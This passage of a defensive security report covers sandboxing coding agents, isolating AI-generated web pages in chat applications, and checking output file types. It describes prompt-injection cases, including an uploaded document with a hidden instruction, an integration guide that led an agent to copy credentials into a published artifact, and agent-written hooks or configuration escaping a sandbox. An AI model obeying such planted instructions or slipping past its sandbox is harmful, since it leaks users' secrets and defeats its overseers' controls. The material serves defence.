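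NVIDIA doesn't accept user approval for an agent's changes to configuration files. Developers who have to approve many actions start approving them without reading, so only a direct edit by the user should count. This is stricter than Cohen's proposal, but for hooks it adds little work, since most developers rarely change them. The agent can still suggest a hook for the developer to paste in. Some developers will paste it without reading it, but they will at least know they have changed a setting.

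NVIDIA's rule would have stopped the hook attack. It is harder to apply to the other findings, because someone has to decide which files count as configuration. Antigravity already blocked writes to .git and to several sensitive files in the .vscode folder, but not to tasks.json. Cursor blocked writes to .git/config, but Git lets a project keep its settings in a folder with a different name. In *Git directories do not have to be called .git*, Cohen (2026) used such a folder's settings to name a helper program, which Git ran when the editor's Git extension scanned the new repository. Cursor had already closed another escape through Git settings in version 2.5, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026). The rule would also miss a Python interpreter, which is not a configuration file.

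An allowlist of files the agent may write would cover cases nobody had foreseen. Lisichkin thinks it would be better than a blocklist, but expects it to break real work within a week. Developers ask for new files all the time, and no list can anticipate all their names and locations.

Approvals are also weak if they apply to a file's location rather than its contents. In an earlier study of Codex CLI, Check Point Research found that an attacker could replace a harmless entry in a project's configuration after the developer had trusted it, and Codex would not ask for approval again. Tying the approval to the file's hash solves this, because any change to the file then requires a new approval.

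### Running helper programs in the sandbox

Blocking writes requires the sandbox's designers to know every file that might start a program. They can avoid much of this work by restricting the programs instead. NVIDIA recommends running the whole editor and everything it starts inside the sandbox, including hooks and the scripts that launch outside tools. The changed Python interpreter could still have run in that setup, but only with the agent's own permissions.

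The operating system should enforce these limits. An application can inspect a command before starting it, but it has little control over what other processes that command starts. Limits set by the operating system apply to those processes too.

A fully sandboxed editor can be awkward to use because developers expect their editor to open other projects, publish code with their credentials and connect to servers. A compromise is to keep the editor outside the sandbox and move inside only the helpers that run code from the workspace, such as hooks, automatic tasks and the search for Python interpreters. The search only has to return a version number and a few paths, which the editor can check before using them. For Git, Cohen suggests that the extension turn off the helper setting when it scans a repository, and ask the user before trusting a repository that has just appeared.

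Agents that build containers need Docker, so blocking it would make them useless for some projects. They can have their own Docker service in a virtual machine that has no access to the developer's home folder. This takes more memory and some setup, but the agents can then start any container without reaching the developer's files.

### Recording which files the agent wrote

Lisichkin would rather have editors stop automatically running workspace configuration that an agent wrote. To do this, the editor needs to know who wrote each file. A log kept by the agent's file-writing tool can miss files created by scripts that the agent runs, so the sandbox has to record all changes, or the host has to compare the workspace before and after each session. The record also needs each file's hash, which a later section covers, so that the editor can tell whether the file has changed since.

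macOS already does something similar. It attaches a tag to files that a sandboxed process creates, and the service that starts applications refuses to run tagged ones. The Antigravity attack got around this by building its application on a kind of file system that cannot store such tags. A missing tag is therefore poor evidence that a file is safe. It is better to keep the record outside the workspace, where the agent cannot change it, and to treat any file without an entry as untrusted.

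The record also has to survive when files move. If the developer commits an agent-written hook and a colleague clones the project, the colleague's editor treats the hook as an ordinary project file. NVIDIA warns that one poisoned hook configuration can reach everyone who clones the repository. A team can reduce this risk by requiring a person to review changes to such files before they enter the shared project, whoever wrote them.

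### Configuration that the agent has to edit

None of these controls can simply forbid the agent to touch files that cause code to run, because the agent then couldn't finish some ordinary tasks. A new test often needs a change to the test configuration. Adding a package can mean changing the build file, and some build files contain commands. If the agent has to ask about each of these edits, the developer gets the stream of approval requests that NVIDIA warns about.

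It helps to separate files by what makes them run. Hooks, Git helpers, and tasks that start when a project opens all run without the developer deciding to run them. Agents seldom need to change these files, so it is reasonable to block all changes to them except those the developer allows by hand. Build and test files run when someone starts a build or a test. The agent can edit them freely as long as it runs them in its sandbox, and the developer can review the changes along with the rest of the code.

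This still doesn't protect a developer who runs the project outside the sandbox. A harmful line in an ordinary source file would run with the developer's permissions, and no rule about configuration would catch it. NVIDIA's guidance explicitly excludes wrong or manipulated output and treats it as the user's responsibility. A developer can realistically check a small change by reading the code, but when an agent has written thousands of lines in an afternoon, it is safer to run the project in a sandbox too, at least until someone has reviewed it.

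## Showing generated web pages safely

When someone asks a chat application for a web page, the application often displays the page beside the conversation, and the browser runs any scripts in it. Open WebUI, a chat application that organisations install on their own servers, has had a long series of flaws in this kind of display. Its users can share chats, so a harmful page in one person's chat can reach a colleague.

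### Origins and login tokens

Browsers separate websites by origin, which is the combination of scheme, host name and port in an address. For example, https://chat.example.com and https://files.example.com have different origins because their host names differ. Under the same-origin policy, a script can read the pages and stored data of its own origin but not those of another. The policy depends on where a page came from, not who wrote it, so if an application serves a page written by a model from its own origin, the browser gives that page the same access as the application's own code.

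When a user logs in to Open WebUI, the server issues a token that the browser sends with later requests in place of the password. Open WebUI keeps the token in localStorage, browser storage that any script running in the same origin can read. If a generated page runs in Open WebUI's origin, a script in the page can therefore copy the token, and anyone who receives the copy can use the account.

Keeping the token in a cookie that scripts cannot read would prevent the copying, but a script could still act as the user. Averlon's *CVE-2026-59214* describes how Open WebUI ran Python code from chats in the browser, within the application's own origin. Once a victim clicked Run, the code could send requests that the server accepted as the victim's own, and some could reach administrator-only functions. Version 0.10.0 fixed this. The reliable fix is to run generated code in a different origin.

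### Two permissions that cancel the protection

An iframe is an HTML element that shows one web page inside another. Its sandbox attribute restricts the inner page and is separate from the sandbox where a model's code runs. According to Vanilla Breeze, an empty sandbox attribute blocks scripts, forms and pop-ups and gives the page an origin that matches no other. Developers can restore individual permissions by adding values such as allow-scripts.

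Open WebUI's HTML view restored three permissions in the iframe's sandbox attribute: allow-scripts, allow-forms and allow-same-origin. The last lets the inner page keep the origin it would have had without the sandbox attribute. Here, that was Open WebUI's own origin, because the application inserted the generated HTML itself. Scripts in that HTML could then run and read the login token. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2704* (2026), the advisory for this flaw (CVE-2026-45303), notes that a few restrictions remained, such as a ban on alert boxes, but that the attribute no longer gave much protection.

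A penetration tester found the flaw in version 0.5.4 while working for a customer, and version 0.6.5 fixed it. By itself it only let users attack their own sessions. The advisory gives four routes to someone else's:

- The attacker persuades the victim to type in a prompt that produces the script.
- The victim makes a copy of a chat that the attacker has shared.
- The victim uploads a document with a hidden instruction and asks the model to show its contents.
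- The victim imports a chat that the attacker has prepared.

The advisory rates the severity as high, at 7.7 out of 10, but describes exploitation as very unlikely. That judgement is reasonable when the victim has to enter a stranger's prompt or import a stranger's chat. It is less convincing for the uploaded document, because that attack is ordinary prompt injection and people often upload documents they haven't read. The attack would still require the model to reproduce the script and the user to display it as a page.

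### The same mistake in other displays

Open WebUI shows generated material in many places, and its developers had to fix them one at a time. The table lists six of the flaws in the order they were fixed, which differs from the order of their CVE numbers. CVE-2026-45303, for example, was published in May 2026, about a year after the release that fixed it.

| Display | Flaw | What went wrong | Fixed in |
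|---|---|---|---|
| Generated HTML | CVE-2026-45303 | The iframe allowed both scripts and the application's origin | 0.6.5 |
| Chat text | CVE-2025-46719 | The application inserted HTML from a message into its own page | 0.6.6 |
| SVG images | CVE-2026-45346 | HTML added after the drawing ran in the application's origin | 0.6.31 |
| Frames embedded in a response | CVE-2026-26193 | The same two permissions, whatever the user's settings | 0.6.44 |
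| Preview of files on a terminal server | CVE-2026-70486 | The same two permissions, whatever the user's settings | 0.11.0 |
| Preview of a web service on a terminal server | CVE-2026-87995 | The same two permissions | 0.11.1 |

The chat text flaw arose because Open WebUI searched each message for the opening words of an iframe that pointed to one of its own stored files. If it found them, it inserted the whole HTML element unchanged, including any script in the element's attributes. The script ran whenever someone opened the chat. OSV's *GHSA-9f4f-jv96-8766* (2026) explains that an attacker with an administrator's token could run any code on the server, because administrators can add Python functions that run there. The flaw also affected the public website where users publish their chats, so a script on that site could have posted a copy of itself to each visitor's profile.

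A user triggered the SVG flaw by asking for a drawing of a green circle and then editing the code to add an HTML element after the drawing. OSV's *CVE-2026-45346* (2026) rates its severity at only 5.1, but the advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-R29H-37FJ-X2W6* (2026), warns that an attacker could take over an account by sharing the chat. The warning is more believable than the score, because a script in this origin can read the same token as in the other cases.

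Open WebUI already had a setting that controlled the same-origin permission by the time of the flaw in embedded frames, but according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2760* (2026), the setting had no effect on these frames. An attacker could alter a saved chat to place a page in such a frame, then send colleagues a link to the chat. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had recorded no exploitation as of February 2026, according to its assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2026-26193* (2026). GitLab's *CVE-2026-26192* (2026) describes a similar flaw in the preview of cited documents.

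The file preview is the closest match to the output files in this report. An administrator can connect Open WebUI to a terminal server, whose files users can open from the chat. The model can also call a tool that opens a file's preview without the user clicking anything. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3641* (2026) reports that the developers had already secured one kind of preview, but a second kind, added in version 0.9.0, always granted both permissions. The flaw has a severity score of 8.2. An attacker needed an account with access to the terminal server, and a prompt injection or some other trick to get the file written and displayed. Open WebUI has no terminal server by default, and installations without one were never affected. A month later, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-87995* (2026) reported the same pair of permissions in another preview.

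A single shared component would help here, as it would with Claude Code's handling of links. But as long as the application serves generated pages from its own address, one wrong word in an attribute exposes the token.

### A separate domain for generated pages

A safer design starts by serving generated pages from another domain. An application at chat.example.com might use example-usercontent.com. Scripts on that domain have a different origin from the application, so they cannot read its token even if a developer grants the iframe the wrong permission. The separate domain also protects users who open the page in its own tab, where no iframe restricts it.

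A subdomain of the main site is a weaker choice, because a site can set cookies for a whole domain and the browser then sends them to every subdomain. A single content domain for all users limits the permissions a site can safely grant. Observable, a platform for interactive notebooks, hosts all of them on observableusercontent.com. According to a reply on its forum, Observable's *Iframe sandbox attribute*, the platform could not grant the same-origin permission there because unrelated notebooks would then be able to read each other's cookies and stored data.

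Giving each page its own subdomain of the content domain solves this. assistant-ui's *Safe Content Frame* describes a service that does so. Its content domain is on the Public Suffix List, a list of domains whose subdomains browsers treat as separate sites, so the pages cannot share cookies either.

A self-hosted application can use a second domain only if someone registers the domain, obtains certificates and configures the server, and many small organisations would not bother. The application can still rely on the iframe alone, as long as it sets the iframe's permissions correctly.

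### An iframe without the same-origin permission

The second step is to leave out allow-same-origin. Scripts in the page still run, but the page has an opaque origin, which the browser treats as different from every other. Open WebUI fixed its file preview this way, and the same-origin permission is now off unless the user turns it on.

This isolation stops some pages from working properly. According to a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), a page with an opaque origin cannot use localStorage, cookies or IndexedDB, the browser's built-in database. A generated to-do list would lose its entries when the user reloads it. Retool, a tool for building internal applications, isolates embedded content by default in self-hosted installations. Retool's *Configure same-origin and sandbox for iframes* explains how customers can change this if a component needs storage.

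If each generated page has its own subdomain, the application can safely grant the permission, because the page can then reach only its own data. Without a separate domain, the application has to refuse the permission, and pages will not keep their data.

### Limiting the page's network access

A page with an opaque origin can still send data out, because the same-origin policy mainly restricts what a script can read. The third step is therefore a content security policy (CSP), a list of rules the browser enforces about where a page may load material from and which servers it may contact. The server normally sends the policy with the page. A strict policy blocks all connections and permits only scripts and styles written in the page itself.

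An application can also put the policy in a meta tag at the top of the generated HTML. Willison (2026), in *Can JavaScript Escape a CSP Meta Tag Inside an Iframe?*, tested whether scripts could remove the policy in Chromium and Firefox. Both browsers applied it as soon as they read it, and scripts could not remove it by editing the tag or replacing the document. An application can therefore use a strict policy without a second domain. It has to insert the policy before any generated content, since a script that comes earlier could run without it.

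The iframe in Open WebUI's file preview had the wrong permissions, but this extra layer protected administrators who had already configured a restrictive policy for files from the terminal server.

Even under a policy that restricts connections, a script can send data out by navigating its own frame to an address that contains the data. smallstack's *Web Component Security Model* names navigation as the remaining limit of a design that otherwise blocks all network requests. The surrounding application can reduce this risk with its own policy listing which addresses may load in its frames.

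Some pages need outside data, such as a map or a weather forecast. In one of Willison's experiments, the user had to approve each new server before the surrounding page allowed a connection to it. This is convenient, but the user sees only the server's name, not what the page will send there. Someone charting confidential sales figures should refuse any server they wouldn't send the figures to.

### Messages between the page and the application

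An isolated page may still need something from the application, such as fresh calendar data. The browser function postMessage lets pages from different origins exchange messages. Each message from the isolated page is a request from untrusted code, so the application should accept only a few kinds of request, check every value and never send the login token in reply.

The application also has to check that each message came from the frame it created, because pages with an opaque origin all report their origin as "null". When the application sends a message, it cannot address an opaque origin by name, so if the frame has moved to another page, that page receives the message. Private data is safer if the generated page has its own subdomain, because the application can then name the intended recipient.

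The most damaging mistake would be to accept a general message from the page, such as "call this address for me", because that would restore the access that the iframe had removed. A specific message such as "get today's appointments" is much safer, because the application determines what to fetch and the user can approve that action.

### Downloading instead of displaying

The last step is to avoid displaying pages in the application when nobody needs to see them there. The server can mark a file as an attachment, which makes the browser save it instead of opening it. The server should also tell the browser not to guess the file's type, for reasons the next section covers.

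Downloading a generated page protects the login token but moves the risk to the user's computer. A saved page opens without the iframe or any policy the server would have sent, so its scripts can contact any server. A policy written into the HTML would still apply after the download. Downloading is a good default for formats the application can't display safely, but an isolated preview is usually safer for web pages.

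### How Anthropic and OpenAI host pages

Anthropic's documentation describes most of the design above for artifacts, the generated pages that Claude can publish. claude.ai loads each artifact from a subdomain of claudeusercontent.com under a strict CSP. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Artifacts* adds that every artifact has its own subdomain. OpenAI's *Reference* and *Add UI to your MCP server* describe a comparable design for plugin components, small interfaces that outside developers build for ChatGPT.

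| | Claude artifacts | ChatGPT plugin components |
|---|---|---|
| Address | A separate subdomain of claudeusercontent.com for each artifact | web-sandbox.oaiusercontent.com by default, and a unique origin for each plugin submitted to OpenAI |
| Network access | Only certain outside hosts, for fonts and common script libraries | Servers that the developer declares, which OpenAI checks in its review |
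| Access to outside services | claude.ai makes the calls with the viewer's account, after the viewer agrees | The component sends messages to ChatGPT, which calls the plugin's tools |

OpenAI and Anthropic differ mainly in who sets the network rules. OpenAI can let plugin developers choose their servers because it reviews each plugin before release. Nobody reviews a page that a model has just written, so Anthropic applies one fixed policy to all such pages.

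ChatGPT is more permissive than Anthropic's policy with pages generated in a conversation. OpenAI's *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT* describes previews in a sandbox that may ask the user before connecting to outside resources, and administrators can control network access. For canvas, ChatGPT's editing view, OpenAI's *What is the canvas feature in ChatGPT* warns that displaying a page can cause outside network requests. This approach allows more useful pages but also gives data a way to leave.

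OpenAI also hosts complete generated websites through a feature called Sites. According to go9x's *What is ChatGPT Sites and How to Use It*, these websites use chatgpt.site by default, which is separate from ChatGPT's own address. OpenAI's *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites* explains how owners can connect their own domain or subdomain instead. If a company uses a subdomain of its main website, the browser may send the company's cookies to the generated site, so a separate domain is safer.

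Anthropic is stricter about downloads than the basic design requires. The artifact viewer blocks any download that a page starts itself, and a page can offer a file only through a separate feature, which must be declared when Claude publishes the page. Without this rule, a page could offer visitors a harmful program that appeared to come from claude.ai.

Pluto Security tested the network rules with an artifact that tried to send data to an outside server in five ways, and the browser blocked all five. Pluto also found no way for a page to use the author's connected accounts in place of the viewer's. Pluto sells security for AI systems and would gain from finding holes, which makes these results more credible.

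### What an isolated page can still do

An isolated page can still deceive users by imitating the login form of a bank, or of the chat application that displays it, inside a site they trust. Anthropic's policy would prevent the page from sending a typed password to an outside server. But the page could show an invoice with an attacker's account number or a prompt to call a fraudulent help line, since neither needs a network connection.

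Labelling generated pages helps a little. Anthropic marks a public artifact as unverified for viewers who are outside the publisher's organisation or have not signed in, while signed-in colleagues see who published it. An application should put such a label outside the iframe, where the page cannot cover or change it. It should also never ask for a password inside a frame that shows generated content.

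If the page has network access, it can send out anything the user types into it and everything it contains, such as the customer records in a dashboard. Isolating the page from the application does not protect those records, because the model put them in the page.

A page can also contain data that the browser doesn't display. Pluto Security gave a coding agent a supplier's integration guide containing an instruction to put local passwords into a page. In 10 of 85 attempts, the agent copied test credentials from a private file into a hidden part of the page and published the page as an Artifact. Artifacts start out private, but anyone the author later shared this one with could have read the credentials in its source. Anthropic's server did not inspect the content before publishing. A scan for known password and key formats would catch credentials copied unchanged, but an attacker could have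 the agent encode them first.

### Sanitising or isolating

Applications can also sanitise HTML, which means removing anything that could run code or load resources before inserting the rest into their own page. A sanitiser reads the HTML, keeps the elements and attributes on an allowlist, and discards the others. DOMPurify is a widely used sanitiser.

Sanitising is enough for material that needs only formatting, such as headings, tables and lists in a chat reply. The text becomes part of the application's page, so it scrolls, prints and resizes with the rest of it, which is awkward to do with an iframe. The allowlist should also exclude images from outside addresses because of the leaks described earlier.

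The weakness of sanitising is that the application has to do it everywhere it inserts HTML. Corgea's *Open WebUI has stored XSS via unsanitized Office/Excel/DOCX file preview rendering* describes a spreadsheet preview that inserted converted HTML without DOMPurify. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.8.0, but it was exploitable again in version 0.8.12. Corgea's *Open WebUI vulnerable to Stored DOM XSS via prompts* describes the same omission in a feature that inserts saved prompts into the chat window. A CSP that blocked inline scripts on the application's own page would have limited the damage, but Open WebUI did not set one by default.

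An HTML sanitiser also doesn't check other formats that the application interprets. Open WebUI drew charts from descriptions in Vega, a chart language, and a description could include an address to load data from. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-70480* explains that this let an attacker make another user's browser send requests to addresses the attacker chose. The fix has to be in the chart library's settings, which should limit where it may load data from.

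Isolation is necessary for any page that needs its scripts, such as an interactive chart or a small game, because a sanitiser would remove them. Isolation protects the user's account if the iframe's permissions are set correctly or the page has its own domain. A page that contains private data also needs the network limits.

Some material can be shown without running scripts or being placed in the application's own page. An application can show an SVG drawing in an ordinary image element, where browsers don't run its scripts. If HTML has been added after the drawing, the image fails to load. For a document preview, the application can sanitise the converted HTML and show it in an iframe that doesn't allow scripts. If a developer later forgets the sanitiser, as happened in the spreadsheet preview, the browser still won't run any scripts in the document.

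## Checking that a file is the type it claims to be

In Open WebUI before version 0.9.5, an attacker could take over the account of a logged-in user who opened a malicious SVG profile picture in a new tab (CVE-2026-56398). Open WebUI displays profile pictures in image elements, where browsers do not run SVG scripts. When a user opens the picture's address directly, however, the browser treats the SVG as a page and runs its scripts.

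### A profile picture that contained a script

Open WebUI lets people log in through an outside service, such as a company's account system, which passes on the address of the user's profile picture. According to the project's advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-3wgj-c2hg-vm6q* (2026), Open WebUI fetched the picture and guessed its MIME type, a standard label for a file's format, from the file extension in the address. If the address ended in .svg, Open WebUI stored the label image/svg+xml and later sent it with the picture. A script in the SVG file then ran in Open WebUI's origin, where it could read the viewer's login token.

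Open WebUI already had a check that accepted only PNG, JPEG, GIF and WebP profile pictures, but pictures from an outside login skipped it. VulnCheck's *Open WebUI* attributes the flaw to guessing the file's type from its extension instead of using the Content-Type header, in which a web server declares the MIME type of what it sends. This is only part of the explanation, because the file really was an SVG and a perfect type detector would have given the same answer. Open WebUI needed to refuse formats that profile pictures don't need.

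The header would not have been trustworthy either, because the attacker can run the server that sends the picture and declare any type. Wiz's *CVE-2026-56398* (2026), a summary written by AI, reports that the advisory recommends comparing the header with a list of permitted types. This check would still have helped, because Open WebUI would have passed the SVG on with a permitted label such as image/png, and a current browser would have shown a broken image. But a program on the host that ignores labels and looks at the bytes would have treated the file as an SVG.

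MITRE's *CVE-2026-56398* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.3 out of 10 and lists no known exploitation as of 15 July. It was one of four similar flaws in Open WebUI. The developers fixed the one in ordinary profile pictures in version 0.8.0, according to GCVE's *GHSA-6gh2-q7cp-9qf6* (2026). OSV's *GHSA-3856-3vxq-m6fc* (2026) describes the same problem in pictures for webhooks, which let outside programs post in a channel. Pictures for models also had the problem until version 0.9.6. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54013* (2026), the advisory on the model pictures, recommends checking a picture's type both before storing it and before sending it. The second check catches files that reached storage by an unexpected route.

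### Four sources of a file's type

A host can identify a file's type from its extension, its declared MIME type, its file signature or a full parse. A file signature is a set of characteristic bytes, usually at the start of a file.

| Source | What it shows for a PNG image | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The name ends in .png | Whoever names the file |
| Declared MIME type | The label is image/png | Whoever runs the program that sends the file |
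| File signature | The first eight bytes have fixed values | Whoever writes the file |
| Full parse | A decoder can turn the whole file into pixels | The host chooses the decoder, and the file's author chooses the bytes |

Code in a sandbox sets the name and contents of its output files. If the service that hands over the files also runs in the sandbox, as Park found in ChatGPT's, the code may be able to change the declared type as well. Attackers can also fake file extensions on the web, so a draft standard at the IETF, an internet standards body, ruled out using them to determine a download's type. On most sites built with PHP, for example, anyone could add an invented file name to the end of a web address.

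Signatures are harder to get wrong by accident but easy to copy. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) points out that every Windows program starts with the letters MZ, but a text file can too. Word documents, Excel workbooks and Java programs are all ZIP archives and share a signature, so the first bytes do not distinguish a report from a program. HTML, JavaScript and CSV files have no required signature.

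A full parse gives the best evidence of a file's type. *Rhea* (2026), a system for detecting ransomware in cloud storage, uses one to find encrypted files. It unpacks a suspicious file and checks whether the contents follow the rules of the declared format. Encrypted data breaks those rules even if the signature at the start is intact. However, parsing takes longer and exposes the parser to hostile files, so it should run in an isolated worker. A file that parses correctly can also still be harmful, as the HDF5 file at Hugging Face was.

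### When the browser guesses the type

Many web servers declare the wrong type for a file, so browsers have long examined the bytes of the response too and sometimes overruled the declared type. This practice, called content sniffing, becomes dangerous when the website and the browser reach different conclusions. *Content-Type Processing Model* (Barth and Hickson, 2009) describes a case where a site accepts a file as a harmless image, but a browser treats it as HTML and runs its scripts.

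Barth had studied such attacks with Caballero and Song in a paper published the same year. One target was HotCRP, which manages submissions to academic conferences. HotCRP accepted a file as a PostScript document if it began with the right characters. Internet Explorer 7 looked further into the file and treated it as HTML if it found a script tag. Song's *WebBlaze* shows a file that is both a paper and a web page, with a script in the comment that names the document's creator. If a reviewer had opened it, the script would have run and could have submitted a glowing review of the paper.

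Wikipedia's check for GIF images had a smaller gap. It accepted any file that began with GIF8, but Internet Explorer recognised only GIF87 and GIF89. A file that began with GIF88 therefore passed as an image on Wikipedia, but the browser went on to look for HTML in it.

The researchers found these gaps by treating each website's filter as a yes-or-no test and each browser's sniffing as a rule that assigns a type to any sequence of bytes. They then used a solver, a program that finds values meeting a set of conditions, to look for files that the filter would accept and the browser would read as HTML. Internet Explorer 7 and Safari 3.1 were closed source, so the researchers worked out their rules from the compiled programs. They recorded the conditions that a sample file met as the program processed it, then reversed one condition at a time to produce files that took a different path through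 the program. This gave them 948 paths for Internet Explorer and 1,558 for Safari. Using the checks in PHP and the Unix file tool as filters, they found attacks on seven MIME types.

The researchers proposed two rules to make sniffing safer. Ending it altogether would have broken about 1% of responses, and users would have blamed the browser. The first rule is that a browser should never give a response a type with more privileges than the declared one, for example by treating a declared image as HTML. The second is that no other format's signature should start the same way as one of HTML's, so that no file can match both. Google Chrome adopted both rules, and Internet Explorer 8 adopted part of the first.

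WHATWG's *MIME Sniffing* is the current standard. According to Hemsley, who edited it, it removes Internet Explorer's old search for HTML beyond the first bytes. Websites can restrict sniffing further by setting the X-Content-Type-Options header to nosniff. The developer's note *Mime sniffing* (2009) explains that Internet Explorer introduced this header when a browser could treat even a valid PNG as HTML.

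Even with nosniff set, the browser still guesses a file's type if the server declares none or an unknown one. It tries to recognise formats that cannot run scripts, and otherwise treats the file as plain text or unspecified binary data. Firefox's developers discussed this rule in Mozilla's *Enable Content-Type Sniffing when no Type is provided and Xtco-Nosniff is set* after some sites broke because they sent nosniff without a type. A host should therefore always send a type along with nosniff.

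Even then, nosniff only makes the browser keep to the declared type. It would not have stopped the attack through Open WebUI's profile pictures, because Open WebUI declared the SVG as an SVG. It also has no effect on Excel, converters or any other program that opens the file after the download.

### Files that are valid in two formats

The GIF88 file was not a real GIF, and a proper decoder would have rejected it. A polyglot file is harder to catch because it is valid in two or more formats at once. The simplest kind combines a format that programs read from the start with one that they read from the end:

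| Position in the file | Content | Image viewer | Archive program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | PNG signature and picture | Starts here and shows the picture | Skips it |
| Middle | Packed files of a ZIP archive | Has already stopped at the picture's end marker | Unpacks them |
| End | The archive's table of contents | Never reads it | Starts here |

*Where the Polyglots Are* (Koch, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) calls this layout a stack. In a parasite, the second file is inside a comment in the first, and in a cavity, it is inside empty padding in the first. In a zipper, each file is inside the other's comments.

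Criminals use such files. Koch and colleagues searched public reports of attacks, found 15 that involved polyglots, and obtained 30 samples from them. In one attack, the banking malware IcedID arrived in a Windows help file that was also an HTML application, a kind of script that Windows runs with the user's permissions. The help file displayed a harmless window and had Windows open the same file again as an HTML application.

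Polyglots can also get past malware scanners that choose their tests by file type. In an earlier study that Koch and colleagues cite, four commercial products missed all 199 malicious files that combined a JPEG image with a Java program. The products probably identified the files as images and so never examined the programs.

To build a better detector, Koch and colleagues generated polyglots from harmless files, using 32 format combinations based on the real attacks. They trained a neural network called PolyConv on more than a million of these and about 25,000 ordinary files. PolyConv achieved an F1 score of 99.20% at telling polyglots from ordinary files, compared with 93.32% for the best existing tool. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of polyglots found. PolyConv scored 99.47% at naming every format in a file, compared with 83.74% for the best existing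 tool.

The F1 score of 99.20% is less impressive than it looks, because the test set contained about 21 polyglots for every ordinary file. A detector that called every file a polyglot would have scored about 97.7%. On a real service almost all files are ordinary, so the false alarm rate matters most, and the F1 score is a poor measure of it. The training data also left out Office formats. An attacker could evade PolyConv by making the first file in a polyglot so large that the second lies beyond the part the network reads.

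### Magika and the attacker's choice of file

Google's Magika is a neural network that identifies file types from three blocks of 512 bytes, taken from the start, middle and end of a file. Fratantonio and colleagues trained it on 24 million files and tested it on another 1.2 million, covering 113 types. Its average F1 score was 99%, compared with 88% for the best older tool on the types that tool supports. Magika scored 100% on PNG images, 94% on HTML and 84% on plain text. It assigns one type to each file, and its developers left polyglots, which are files valid as more than one type, to future work.

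These scores are for files that nobody had tried to disguise. Fratantonio and colleagues removed samples that antivirus programs had flagged, because malicious files are more likely to hide their type. They warned that attackers might be able to fool Magika with small changes to a file.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) found that changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika in 90% of cases across seven common formats. The researchers changed only bytes that a program opening the file would ignore, such as those in comments, so each file still worked. They also sent a malicious PDF through Gmail, which uses Magika to choose a specialised scanner for each attachment. They had to remove the .pdf extension first, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that extension straight to its PDF scanner. A check that an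 attacker can easily satisfy, such as one on the extension, can therefore still be useful if it limits what they can do to satisfy the others.

Average accuracy is the chance that the detector is right about a file picked at random from the test set. An attacker can instead try many versions of a file against a public copy of the detector and send only one that it misidentifies, so a detector with 99% accuracy can misidentify every file that attacker sends.

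Google has since deployed a modified version of Magika in Gmail. An attacker with large resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed against this version 20% of the time. This is an improvement, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each try had an independent 20% chance, ten tries would have about a 90% chance of at least one success.

Nasr and colleagues aimed to make Magika strong enough that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system, and they do not claim to have solved the problem. Their goal is reasonable for Gmail, which has to accept files in almost any format. A host that asked for a chart has an easier task because it only needs to check that the file is a valid PNG, which a strict parser can do without guessing. Magika is still useful for sorting files with no reliable label and for detecting suspicious mismatches.

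### A procedure for output files

A host can combine these checks as follows:

1. Before the code runs, the host lists the formats the task needs. For a chart, this can be PNG alone.
2. When a file arrives, the host compares its extension, declared type and signature. All of them must match the same format on the list.
3. An isolated worker parses the whole file with a parser for that format only, and rejects missing parts, wrong checksums and data after the end.
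4. If the format allows it, the worker copies the content into a new file, and the host delivers this copy instead of the original.
5. The host gives the file a new name and a MIME type from its own list, and sends it with nosniff.

If any step fails or cannot finish, the host withholds the file. This will sometimes block a file that was mislabeled by accident, such as a JPEG that the model saved with a .png extension. If both formats are on the list, the host can correct the extension and continue.

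Re-encoding, the fourth step, works especially well for images because the user normally needs only the pixels. Koch and colleagues built a tool called ImSan that opens an image with Pillow, a common Python library, and writes the picture to a new file without its metadata. It disarmed all 392 image polyglots in their test. They recommend running it in isolation because Pillow itself has had vulnerabilities. However, a JPEG loses a little quality each time it is re-encoded, and photographers may want the metadata. Re-encoding a workbook is much harder because an equivalent copy would have to preserve formulas and charts.

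### A chart.png that contains an SVG

Suppose a user asks for a chart, and the code saves an SVG drawing as chart.png. This is probably a mistake, but the drawing could contain a script. The extension is on the list, and so is the declared type if the sandbox's file service derived it from the extension. The signature does not match, because a PNG starts with eight fixed bytes and this file starts with an angle bracket. The host withholds the file and tells the model it is not a PNG. The model can then save the chart again in the right format.

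An attacker could put the eight PNG bytes in front of the drawing. The file would pass the second step but fail the parse, because the rest of a PNG must consist of blocks that each have a stated length and a checksum. A more careful attacker could put the SVG text in a comment block of a genuine PNG. That file would also pass the parse, but the re-encoded copy would contain only the picture.

If the host skipped the checks and sent the original file as image/png with nosniff, the browser would just show a broken image. Making thumbnails on the host could be riskier. Some image programs choose a decoder based on a file's bytes and ignore its name, so they would open chart.png as an SVG and might follow references to local files or internal addresses. The host can prevent this by specifying which decoder to use. Pillow, for example, accepts a list of permitted formats when it opens a file.

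Some users want an SVG, for instance to enlarge a chart for a poster. The host then has to allow the format rather than convert the drawing to pixels, because a pixel image would blur when enlarged. The host can remove scripts and external references, show the drawing in an image element and offer the file as a download.

### Plain text

Strict parsing does little to check plain text, because almost any sequence of characters is valid. A type detector may also mistake a program for plain text. Koch and colleagues found that libmagic, the library behind the Unix file tool, does this with PowerShell and JavaScript programs. The host should therefore give a text file the .txt extension itself, so that double-clicking the file normally opens it in an editor instead of running it.

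Text can also contain the terminal control codes mentioned earlier. Many of them start with the escape character, byte 27, which ordinary text doesn't need. Even a lone carriage return can deceive a reader, because it returns the cursor to the start of the line and lets later characters cover earlier ones. A program that converts control characters into visible symbols should leave tabs and normal line breaks alone. The conversion also removes the colours that many build tools add to their logs. If users miss them, the program can permit colour codes but no other escape codes.

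Filtering characters cannot remove an instruction to another model, because the instruction is made of ordinary words. A file called summary.txt could contain an accurate summary followed by a request to send the user's other documents to a web address. Re-encoding a picture doesn't help either, since a model may read and follow words drawn in a chart. The operator has to limit what the next model can do after reading the file. A model that only summarises documents needs no network access, and a model that can send messages should ask the user before sending one.

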